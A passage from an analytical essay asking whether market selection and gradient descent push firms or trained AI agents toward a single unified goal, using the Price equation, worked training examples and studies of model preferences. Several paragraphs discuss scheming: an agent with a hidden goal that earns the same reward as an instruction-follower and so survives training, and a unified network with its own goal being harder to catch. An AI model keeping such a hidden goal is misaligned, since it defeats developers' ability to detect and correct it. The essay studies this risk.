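Here z is the trait, such as how unified a firm's goal is, and z̄ is its average. A firm leaves w successors, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is large if firms with more of the trait leave many more successors. Δz is the difference in the trait between a firm and its successors, and E means the average over all firms. If successors are exact copies, Δz is zero and only selection changes the average, but if they are nothing like the original, imperfect inheritance can cancel most of selection's effect.

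The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the equation to argue that companies hardly evolve at all. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives conditions that have to hold over many rounds before selection can build anything complicated:

- The competitors make copies of themselves.
- They differ substantially from one another.
- Some leave many more copies than others.
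- The same traits go on helping.
- Copies inherit those traits very accurately, even over many generations.
- Newcomers frequently make up a large share of the population.

Companies differ and compete, and they sometimes set up new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its top executives, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection more than four generations ago have been lost. DNA, by comparison, copies with about one error in 100 million letters. Accurate copying matters because even a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread. Yudkowsky estimated that companies had gone through ten generations at most.

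Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, so the ones we see are better on average than all those that have ever existed. Similarly, a star that burns out quickly is less likely to be in the sky tonight. But new stars don't inherit the long life of old ones, so this selection doesn't make later generations of stars last longer.

Gwern makes a similar case in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies vary and some fail, but they can't clone themselves as bacteria can. A division that a company spins off may have none of what made the parent successful, and a company it buys keeps its own character. If companies could clone themselves, the descendants of one excellent company from fifty years ago might by now have taken over every industry. Instead, large gaps in efficiency between companies last for a long time.

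Gwern also points out that bankruptcy gives little information about a firm's decisions. Whether a company went bankrupt is one bit of information, but the outcome depends on millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, where to rent and what to advertise. If the company fails, the cause could be a bad accountant, the wrong city or a war. This is the credit assignment problem, and gradient descent has a far more detailed signal for solving it. Managers know much more than that one bit, because they also see monthly accounts and hear from customers.

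### A hundred firms

A hypothetical industry shows how much inheritance matters. Of its 100 firms, 50 have a unified goal and 50 are patchworks. Each year 8 percent of the unified firms and 12 percent of the patchworks close, and new firms replace them.

In the first year four unified firms and six patchworks close, which leaves 46 and 44. Unified firms now make up 51.1 percent of the survivors. The selection part of the Price equation gives the same 1.1 points:

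(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04) ÷ 0.90 = 0.011

where 0.04 is the difference between the two survival rates and 0.90 is the average survival rate. A year's survival is thus very weak evidence about any one firm. Someone who thought it equally likely to be unified or a patchwork should move only from 50 to 51 percent.

The unified share after that depends on how the ten newcomers are formed. If founders start from scratch, and half of new firms are unified, the share slowly rises to 60 percent and stays there, because 4.8 unified firms and 4.8 patchworks then close in an average year and the same number of each type open. If each newcomer instead copies a randomly chosen survivor perfectly, the ratio of unified firms to patchworks grows by about 4.5 percent every year without limit.

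| Years | Unified share if newcomers start from scratch | Unified share if newcomers copy survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 75% |
| 50 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% |

In the industry without copying, patchworks fail 50% more often than unified firms but still hold 40 out of 100 places indefinitely. An economist studying that industry would find many of these incoherent firms and could easily conclude that incoherence does no harm.

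Imperfect copying can be even worse for unified firms than no copying. Suppose newcomers that copy a patchwork always succeed, but only 80 percent of those that copy a unified firm become unified, and the rest become patchworks. The unified share then settles at about 55 percent. If fewer than about 64 percent succeed, unified firms eventually disappear, even though each is more likely to survive than a patchwork. This difference is plausible, because a goal that everyone in a company shares is probably harder to reproduce than a few habits.

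The example is also simpler than real industries. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that models of competition fitted to real data take a very long time to settle, and that weak strategies can survive if they became established early. Large firms are often protected enough to survive without being strong competitors. The review also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time in this model, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection may favor less skilled firms.

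### Imitation, takeovers and redesign

Firms can improve by copying each other, even if none of them go bankrupt or produce new firms. Alchian gave imitation the role that heredity has in biology. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and when they copy it badly they sometimes discover something better by accident. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) apply the same idea more formally, treating routines and habits as what firms copy, so that a good routine can spread through an industry.

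A reader made this point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Another replied that in practice imitation is slow. W. Edwards Deming and others promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but in this commenter's experience few companies had adopted it even after 1987, when the United States created a national award for quality. The commenter offers no figures, but the example is hard to explain if good methods spread quickly, because these methods were written down and people traveled around teaching them.

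The effect of imitation also depends on what firms copy. Alchian's examples are rules of thumb, such as conventional markups, following a competitor's prices, and "proper" advertising budgets. A firm that takes its pricing rule from one competitor and its advertising rule from another may become more profitable but less unified. Firms can also copy bad traits along with good ones. A company that copies a rival's successful sales department might also copy the bonus scheme that sets sales against production.

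Takeovers make selection stronger, because a buyer can replace the managers of a company that could do better but is too profitable to go bankrupt. The buyer can also impose a single goal on the company. But if Gwern is right that acquired companies keep their own character, the buyer may just end up with another division that has a different goal.

The best reply is that managers redesign companies on purpose. Yudkowsky agrees that the complicated features of companies come mostly from human intelligence, with bankruptcy adding a little information at the end. Leitax, for instance, improved its planning without having to fail first. A determined chief executive could presumably unify a company much faster than selection would.

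Redesign also has limits. Alchian compares a manager who improves things step by step to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, the manager may not know whether a step was an improvement, because sales might have risen anyway. Managers can also remove waste without removing the disagreement behind it, as happened at Leitax.

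For these reasons, competition among firms is fairly gentle, but stronger competition would change the 100-firm industry a lot. Suppose rivals improve so much that 50 percent of patchworks close each year instead of 12 percent, while unified firms still close at 8 percent. Even if newcomers start from scratch, the unified share now settles at 86 percent. If they copy survivors perfectly, it passes 99 percent within eight years. The patchworks are as capable as before, but their rivals are better. Patchworks held 40 of the 100 places under gentler competition, which would not have predicted this. Likewise, the survival of incoherent companies today doesn't show that they would survive much stronger selection.

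## Does gradient descent press harder than a market, and toward what?

Gradient descent seems to exert much stronger pressure than competition between companies, because it adjusts every weight in a network at every step. But strong pressure toward high scores doesn't necessarily push the network toward having one goal.

### One step of gradient descent

A network with only two weights shows what each adjustment involves. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

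output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 4. The network's output is 1 + 2 = 3, which is 1 too low. Training needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. Here it is half the squared error, or ½ × (3 − 4)² = 0.5. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error times that weight's input:

- slope for w₁ = (3 − 4) × 1 = −1
- slope for w₂ = (3 − 4) × 2 = −2

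The gradient is (−1, −2). Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the loss, and raising w₂ reduces it twice as fast. After one step with a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.1 and 1.2, and the output becomes 1.1 + 2.4 = 3.5, which halves the error.

A company that learns only that it lost money has nothing like these slopes. Even a manager with good accounts doesn't know how much profit would have changed if each employee had worked slightly differently. Engineers who knew only the network's exact loss would have to nudge one weight at a time and run the network again after each nudge, which takes two extra runs here and billions in a large network. Gradient descent gets all the slopes at once, using a few times the computation of one run.

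Language models also get this kind of correction very often. In the first stage of training, the model predicts every token in the text (a word or part of a word), and each prediction is corrected. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Yudkowsky estimates that companies have gone through ten generations at most.

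### One reward for a long task

In reinforcement learning there is usually no correct answer to compare with each action. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives the basic formula, known as the policy gradient:

slope of expected reward = average over attempts of Σₜ [ R × slope of log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and R is the reward for the whole attempt. The sum runs over all the actions in the attempt, but R is the same for all of them. Most methods first subtract an average reward from R. GRPO, a widely used method, has the network attempt the same task several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in the two successes gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the six failures gets −0.25.

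The researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a network to play the video game Pong in this way, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes his explanation. Suppose the network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. Training makes all 2,400 decisions in the won games more likely and all 17,600 in the lost games less likely, including any good returns early in a lost game. These errors in training average out in the end, but the network needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

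The policy gradient measures precisely how each weight contributed to each action, as in the two-weight example, but only crudely how each action contributed to the result. This matters more as tasks get longer. In one setup that Zhang describes, agents repairing software took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens per task. A wrong command on the third turn causes dozens of correct commands after it to receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the useful information about each action, relative to the noise, is roughly 100 times weaker than in a one-turn task.

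Suppose running the tests before editing a program raises an agent's chance of success from 50 to 52 percent. It takes about 10,000 attempts, half with the tests run first and half without, to tell this effect from luck with reasonable confidence. An AI developer can pay for that many attempts, but nobody can rerun a company that often to test one of its practices.

Reinforcement learning with one reward per long attempt therefore resembles a market more than prediction training does, because it too gives a single result for a long series of decisions. It is still more effective than a market, because the network keeps what it learned in earlier attempts, whereas new companies resemble old ones only loosely. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also reports that, on Atari games, a method that randomly varied whole networks and favored the high scorers needed three to ten times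 as many attempts as policy-gradient methods.

Reinforcement learning also needs a capable network to start from. Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Agents that start by pressing keys at random almost never earn a reward, so they have almost nothing to learn from. Developers now start with a language model.

### Finer feedback for agents

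Developers know that a single reward gives too little feedback on a long task. When Cursor announced its coding model *Composer 2.5* in May 2026, it said credit assignment was getting harder now that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its solution included training with written feedback on particular parts of an attempt.

Another approach is to restart from the middle of an attempt. Suppose that three of ten continuations from some point succeed. If the original attempt succeeded, its next action gets a credit of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If nine of ten continuations succeed from a later point, the next action there gets only 0.1, because success was already likely. Zhang points out that this is harder with agents, since restoring the text of an attempt doesn't restore the websites, files and programs that the agent changed.

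Researchers can also compare attempts with each other. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), models summarized their progress and cited the turns that produced important evidence. Training strengthened a turn more than others if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a similar turn, and it could penalize a turn more if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones did. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 37 percentage points on a test that requires long searches, 8.5 points more than the best competing method. The test had only 83 questions, so that lead is about seven questions.

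Assigning credit more finely doesn't always improve training. Estimates for single steps are noisier than those for whole attempts, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two in proportions that vary from step to step. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the model grade an agent's work token by token. When they gave the grader a complete successful demonstration at every turn, the agent ended up worse than before training, because the grader rewarded copying the demonstration even where the copied action was wrong for the agent's situation. Short notes on what had gone wrong at each turn worked better.

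These methods strengthen the pressure, but it is less clear that they favor a unified objective. Yin and colleagues assume that the turns of an attempt contribute independently to its outcome. A search that helped in two attempts gets extra credit regardless of which plan it was part of, which would suit an agent made of useful habits at least as well as one with a single plan. Companies face a similar choice in how they pay people. A bonus for each sale gives a salesperson a much clearer incentive than a share of the company's profit, but it also gives them a reason to ignore the production schedule.

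### What training leaves alone

The two-weight network also shows how strong pressure can leave a lot undecided. It has one training example, and any weights for which w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 give the right answer. Gradient descent finds one such pair, but which pair it finds depends on where it starts:

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output for inputs 1 and 2 | Output for inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
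| 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 |

All three networks finish with a loss of zero, yet their outputs for the new inputs range from 3.2 to 8. More training on the same example won't reduce this difference, because the difference doesn't affect the loss.

An agent's goals could be undecided in the same way. Training rewards performance on the training tasks, so if a patchwork of heuristics and an agent with a unified objective do equally well on them, training doesn't favor either. Grace describes two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither of them will let the car leave. Training that rewarded staying parked wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Grace argues that the disagreement still matters because the unhappy couple will probably settle it and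 drive off. But settling it requires someone who notices the conflict and wants to end it.

More varied training rules out more of the possible solutions. If the two-weight network also had to output 5 for inputs 2 and 1, only the weights 2 and 1 would fit both examples, so all three networks would learn them. Similarly, an agent trained on enough different tasks may have to learn something more general than a list of habits.

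Gradient descent also can't pick the best possible network, because it changes the existing one in small steps. Suppose an agent with good habits completes 80 percent of its tasks, and an agent that planned everything toward one goal would complete 95 percent. If a half-developed planner interferes with the habits and lowers the score to 70 percent, training will tend to suppress it. The agent is then stuck at 80 percent, like Alchian's grasshopper on its rock. But if the planner takes over only where no habit applies, it can develop without lowering the score at any stage.

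Reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the agent at least occasionally tries. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, says the main effect of training a model to do something in one circumstance is to make similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. This sounds more like acquiring habits than adopting a goal. But two actions can be similar because they serve the same purpose, and a network that learns this kind of similarity is closer to having a goal.

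### Does long and varied work favor a single goal?

Grace believes there is a force toward coherence and describes three ways it could act. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, the process that creates agents may favor coherent ones, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Training is an example of the second.

Grace gives the example of a software assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 a week for roughly what was on offer at $5. Shah objected that any behavior fits some set of preferences, so the assistant might simply like this sequence of purchases. Grace replies that the preferences behind the purchases matter too. If the assistant cares about money and gym access but weighs them inconsistently, it has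 a reason to change, and Grace guesses it would end up pursuing much the same things with less waste. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans has a similar problem, since each spends effort undoing what the last one started.

Training can correct the assistant only if the wasted dollar affects its reward and such offers come up reasonably often. Even then, the assistant might come to value money and gym access consistently, or it might learn a habit of comparing the final price with the first offer. Grace analyzed an agent that reforms itself, and expected training to be similar without analyzing it. Grace also notes that the pressure toward coherence has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

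Long tasks are a better argument for a stable goal. Suppose a user tells a coding agent at the start that the new version of a program must still open old files. Eighty turns later, the agent finds a simpler design that can't open them. Habits like fixing the latest error or shortening the code would favor the simpler design. An agent that checks its choices against the original instruction will do better. If instructions differ from task to task, a fixed habit about old files will not be enough. Training on many such tasks should reward agents that hold a goal for a long time.

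But training here rewards a goal only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that kept protecting old files when the next user wanted them deleted would lose reward. The agent that earns the most reward takes its goal from each new set of instructions, as a building contractor takes goals from each new client, so it has no unified objective.

A contractor can also have a lasting goal, such as getting rich, and do good work for every client because of it. Likewise, a scheming agent would earn the same reward as one that simply follows instructions, so training wouldn't remove its hidden goal. Training wouldn't specifically favor the goal either, because the reward for an attempt doesn't count benefits that arrive after the attempt is scored.

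A patchwork may also do just as well on tasks that seem to need careful reasoning. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze with two arms, where the reward switches arms at unpredictable times. The ideal player would work out the probabilities from every possible sequence of observations, which quickly becomes too much to compute. A trained network might instead count its recent failures and switch arms after enough of them. If this rule earns about as much reward as the full calculation, training won't replace it. Long and varied training therefore seems likely to make agents better at holding a goal, but there is much less reason to expect it to give them one goal for everything.

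### Why evolution is a poor guide

People who expect training to produce strongly goal-directed agents often point out that evolution produced humans. Pope objects that evolution works on two levels. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but that learning is lost at death, and evolution then slightly changes the mix of genes. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that will do the work, and the changes last.

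Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, compares the two processes differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The essay matches evolution to engineers, genes to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained agent. Byrnes adds that if each run of learning takes months, a search that only compares finished runs gets perhaps dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent a learning method.

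Companies are closer to the evolutionary case. Bankruptcy is a slow outer process, and the managers' learning is a fast inner one. So bankruptcy's failure to unify companies is poor evidence about gradient descent, which is fast and acts on the inside. By the same reasoning, human goals are poor evidence that training will produce unified goals. If Byrnes is right about the role of engineers, they set much of the direction of training through the tasks and rewards they choose. Rewarding agents for following many users' instructions pushes in a different direction from rewarding an agent for making as much money as possible over a simulated year.

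### Markets inside AI systems

Some AI systems combine slow selection with fast learning. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a Google DeepMind project in which 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned quickly from points scored during matches, while a slower process used match wins to identify weak agents and replace them with altered copies of better ones. An agent trained only on points might have learned to collect them while its team lost, and one trained only on wins would have had too little information to learn from.

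Other systems contain an actual market. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to whichever rule acted before it. Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker win three auctions in a row, and the finished task earns a reward of 10:

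| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 | 2 |

If the task fails, the checker loses 8 and the other two still make a profit. After enough failures the checker goes bankrupt, so nobody pays the solver 8 for its work, and the solver starts to lose money too. The losses spread backward one agent at a time, without anyone having to work out who was responsible.

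Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built such a market out of language-model agents. All the agents used the same model with fixed weights and differed mainly in their written instructions. Rich agents produced slightly altered copies of themselves, and revised versions replaced bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run with Llama-3.1-8B reached 57 percent and its average run 43.9 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for the same model working alone. The market did better on questions about company filings, averaging 52.5 percent against 45 percent for a single agent. It scored only 26 percent on those questions when the researchers stopped replacing bankrupt agents.

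In the filings test, each agent could use only one tool, so Qi and colleagues added a generalist that could use them all. The generalist population grew briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become long and vague, while the specialists' had become more precise. One test with a fixed model can't establish a general rule, but selection for good results didn't have to favor the most complete agent.

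This kind of selection is slow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that trying out large numbers of simple agents is less efficient than gradient descent, which uses gradients to guide its search. They suggest systems that train mostly by gradient descent and use a market when a change to the network's structure seems worthwhile, or markets in which every agent learns by gradient descent.

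Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, tested something close to the last of these at Google DeepMind. They kept the language models fixed but gave each agent a small network that learned how much to bid. An agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. If it expects to sell for 6 and its own work costs 1, the task is worth 5 to it, and it learns to bid less than 5 to make a profit. Earlier researchers had proved that under certain auction rules, if every agent has an exact copy to compete with, selfish bidding can produce the best possible behavior for the whole system. Such a system would act as if it had a single objective, although each agent pursued only its own profit.

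However, exact copies leave the winner with no profit, so agents have no reason to take part. The market also fails without competition. If only one agent can do the next step, it learns to bid almost nothing, and the agent before it can't cover its costs. Gemp and colleagues found that markets worked when agents were similar but not identical. Training the bidders harder would not fix a lack of competition, because a buyer with no rivals would only get better at underpaying.

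## Is one network less divided than a firm made of people?

People in a firm work against each other even when they are all competent. One reason is private interest, since those who do the work don't receive everything it earns. Another is that a group can make contradictory decisions even when each member is consistent. A neural network's weights have no private interests, but a network may still combine conflicting judgments much as a board of directors does.

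### Private interests

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) considers a manager who owns a company. Suppose this manager would enjoy a $100,000 office renovation that does nothing for the business. As sole owner, the manager pays the full $100,000. After selling 40 percent of the shares, the manager pays only $60,000 and the new shareholders pay the rest. The renovation now goes ahead even if the manager values it at only $70,000. Shareholders can hire auditors, and the manager can sign a contract that rules out such spending, but both cost money and neither prevents all of the waste. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the total of these expenses and the remaining waste.

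Partners of equal rank have a similar problem, which Bengt Holmström analyzed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose two partners each choose an amount of effort, e. Their output is the sum of the two efforts, they split it equally, and effort costs each of them ½e². Each partner ends up with

(e₁ + e₂) ÷ 2 − ½ × (own effort)²

An extra unit of output is worth only half a unit to the partner who produces it. A little more effort costs e per unit, so each partner stops at 0.5. Both would be better off at 1:

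| Effort of each partner | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With ten partners, each would stop at 0.1, and the surplus would be 0.95 when 5 was possible. Holmström showed that partners who divide all their output among themselves can't solve this by changing the shares, since each would have to receive the whole of every extra dollar. An outsider can solve it by keeping the output unless it reaches the best level, but then the outsider profits whenever the partners fall just short of it.

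The partners stop at an effort of 0.5 because each follows the slope of a private income, which is 0.5 − e. If an engineer could set both efforts directly and used gradient descent to raise the total surplus, the slope for each effort would be 1 − e, so both would rise from 0.5 to 1. Training adjusts a network's weights in the same way as the engineer adjusts the efforts. In the two-weight network of the last section, both weights moved to reduce the same error, and neither had a private payoff or an outside option.

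Conflict between the parts of a network disappears because they all learn from one signal. Gemp and colleagues instead gave each of their bidding agents its own profit to learn from, and a buyer with no rivals learned to underpay. Agency costs can also arise between the developer and the whole network, as they do between a shareholder and a manager. If the network has a goal of its own, a lack of internal conflict could make it more dangerous, just as one embezzler is harder to catch than a conspiracy of ten people, any of whom might confess.

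### Consistent directors and an inconsistent board

Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a plant. They all agree that the company should build it if and only if demand will grow and borrowing will be cheap.

| | Will demand grow? | Will borrowing be cheap? | Build the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
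| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the board has decided that both conditions hold and that it won't build. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question. The board could vote on the two conditions and let the answers decide about the plant, but then it would build a plant that two of its three directors oppose. Better pay wouldn't help, because none of the directors is selfish.

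A single network could contradict itself in a similar way. A language model's choice of the next word depends on a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and different parts may contribute most for different questions. Training would tend to correct a contradiction between two answers only if it lowered the reward, which it wouldn't do if the answers never mattered to the same task.

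### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this kind of division in seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared every pair of items in lists of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the longer-lasting isotope, or which of two people a runaway car should hit.

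Suppose a model has one ranking and makes only random mistakes. If it chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

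Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. The manufacturer whose departments voted on three plans shows how this could make a model's preferences circular. If a model picked the ranking of sales, production or finance at random each time, it would prefer large stocks to steady runs, steady runs to low inventory, and low inventory to large stocks, each two times out of three.

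The team fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and calculated an effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if one ranking explains all the answers, 2 if the model uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if the split is 90 to 10.

| Model | Runaway-car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
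| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A network can thus be undivided on one subject and divided on another. On the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B was also less divided than people. Human answers from an earlier online experiment fitted about 2.6 rankings. The most common ranking protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 percent of the weight, protected doctors, executives and law-abiding people. Gemma 4 31B had only the first, although it had presumably learned from text by people on both sides.

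A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues show that the models often answer as if they had these rankings, but have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

A network can also change its preferences when a user assigns it a role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between tasks and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted the choices. When they told Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with those of its usual assistant character (−0.15). The pattern found in the assistant still predicted the evil character's choices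 better than chance (0.24). Strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other raised the chance of the model picking the first from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six characters.

The characters seem to share some of the machinery for rating options but rate different things highly. A company might similarly keep its accounting department through several chief executives with different plans. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying agent whose preferences influenced every character. This is mild evidence against a single hidden goal in those models, because a schemer would need to keep its goal when its role changed. But the researchers gave the characters ordinary choices between tasks, which might not reveal a goal that matters only rarely.

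### Patchworks of agents and patchworks of heuristics

The strongest objection to the argument from firms is that companies are made of people. A salesperson can notice an unfamiliar problem, make a plan and carry it out over several months. A heuristic such as reading the error message when a test fails can't do any of that. Companies show that a patchwork of general planners can compete even when each planner pursues its own goals, but it doesn't follow that a patchwork of heuristics can.

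Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website about AI alignment, makes this comparison in detail. Companies can reason about almost anything, and can understand and deceive people, because their employees can. Adding employees helps most when many people can work on parts of a problem at once. Boeing's staff can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a crowd of people on the internet.

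Arbital says that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. If so, when a company carries out a clever long-term plan, the plan probably came from one or a few people. This strengthens the objection for scheming, which is a kind of long-term planning. The company's sales and finance departments may be at odds, but the person who thought of the plan had to keep it coherent.

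A company also can't change how its members' brains work, though it can hire, train and dismiss people. According to Arbital, companies' attempts to improve their own thinking tend to end in bureaucracy. In a neural network, training can change any weight. A company might therefore stay incoherent because it can't redesign its parts, and if so, its incoherence is weak evidence about a system whose parts can change.

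Arbital compares companies with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The comparison shows what such an AI could do that a company can't, but not that training would produce one. Arbital also grants that people, like companies, don't meet the conditions for maximizing expected utility. If employees can plan with brains that are fairly incoherent, then general planning doesn't require a unified objective. The argument from firms could therefore be made almost as well using people instead of companies.

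Internal division can also make a company safer. An executive may refuse to commit a profitable crime for fear of prison, and Arbital points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. A single network has no employees who might refuse or call the police, so a bad plan inside it faces less resistance unless some of the network's own habits interfere.

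### How much of a firm's skill is in its routines?

The objection loses force if companies owe most of their skill to routines, because a routine resembles a heuristic much more than a person does. The history of General Motors' car plant in Fremont, California, is close to a test of whether they do. GM closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor quality and high absenteeism. It reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota, using Toyota's production methods and a workforce drawn mostly from the old one. Within about two years it was one of GM's most productive plants. Much the same people had become far better at building cars because they worked in a different system.

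The test wasn't clean, since Toyota also brought in new managers and the company promised workers more job security. Toyota's routines also depended on the workers' judgment. Anyone on the line could stop it after noticing a fault, and managers wanted suggestions for improving each job. GM then struggled for years to get the same results from its other plants, as one would expect if copying the routines wasn't enough.

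A patchwork of heuristics fits Cyert and March's account of routines as stored solutions. Routines may explain most of what a company does well on an ordinary day, but the company needs planners to invent them and to replace them when the market changes. A patchwork with no planner would resemble a company whose staff had all left while its machines kept running, and it might do well until something unexpected happened.

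A trained agent doesn't have to be like that either. It could have many habits and one general ability to plan, but take its goals from each new client, as the building contractor does. Such an agent would have the planning skill that, according to the objection, a patchwork lacks. It would resemble a firm more closely than Grace's tidying machine does, although a firm's planners also have private goals.

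### Would capable members unite?

If a company's members are good planners, they have a reason to settle their differences, because conflict wastes money that they could share. Two AI-alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, disagreed about a simple case of this. Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms, and together they make up a small market. Someone offers the market two trades:

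- Alice loses 1 pepper, and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers, and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice blocks one trade and Bob blocks the other, so the market takes neither. If it had taken both, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. Nobody can pump money out of this market, because Alice and Bob each refuse any trade that would make them worse off. But the market passes up a guaranteed gain, which an agent that maximized one score would not do. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents doesn't generally act like an agent.

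Soares replied that if Alice and Bob were smart, they would accept both trades and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper richer. If someone banned such payments, they could still agree in advance to accept every offer they expected to benefit them both. Wentworth accepted some of this but pointed out that most real systems don't make such deals. The organs of a body don't, and human traders often don't either. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

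Their disagreement is mostly about how capable the members are. Soares thinks companies stay divided because people find it hard to bargain, trust each other and foresee which deals will come up. Companies might then be less divided if their members were much better at this. A deal between Leitax's sales and finance departments could presumably have avoided some of the $32 million of surplus stock, but the departments needed an outside team to design one.

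Inside a network, no one has to strike a deal, build trust or make side payments. If an agent's reward is the total number of peppers and both offers arrive in the same task, accepting both earns 2 more peppers than refusing both. Reinforcement learning will strengthen that choice once the agent has tried it. But if the two offers never appear in the same task, and the agent loses reward when it accepts the trade that gives up a pepper, training may teach it to refuse that trade every time. In this way, habits learned in separate tasks could fail to add up to a single goal.

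### Do one model's preferences fit together?

Researchers have also asked language models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer A or B, and asked about each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of scores that explained the answers:

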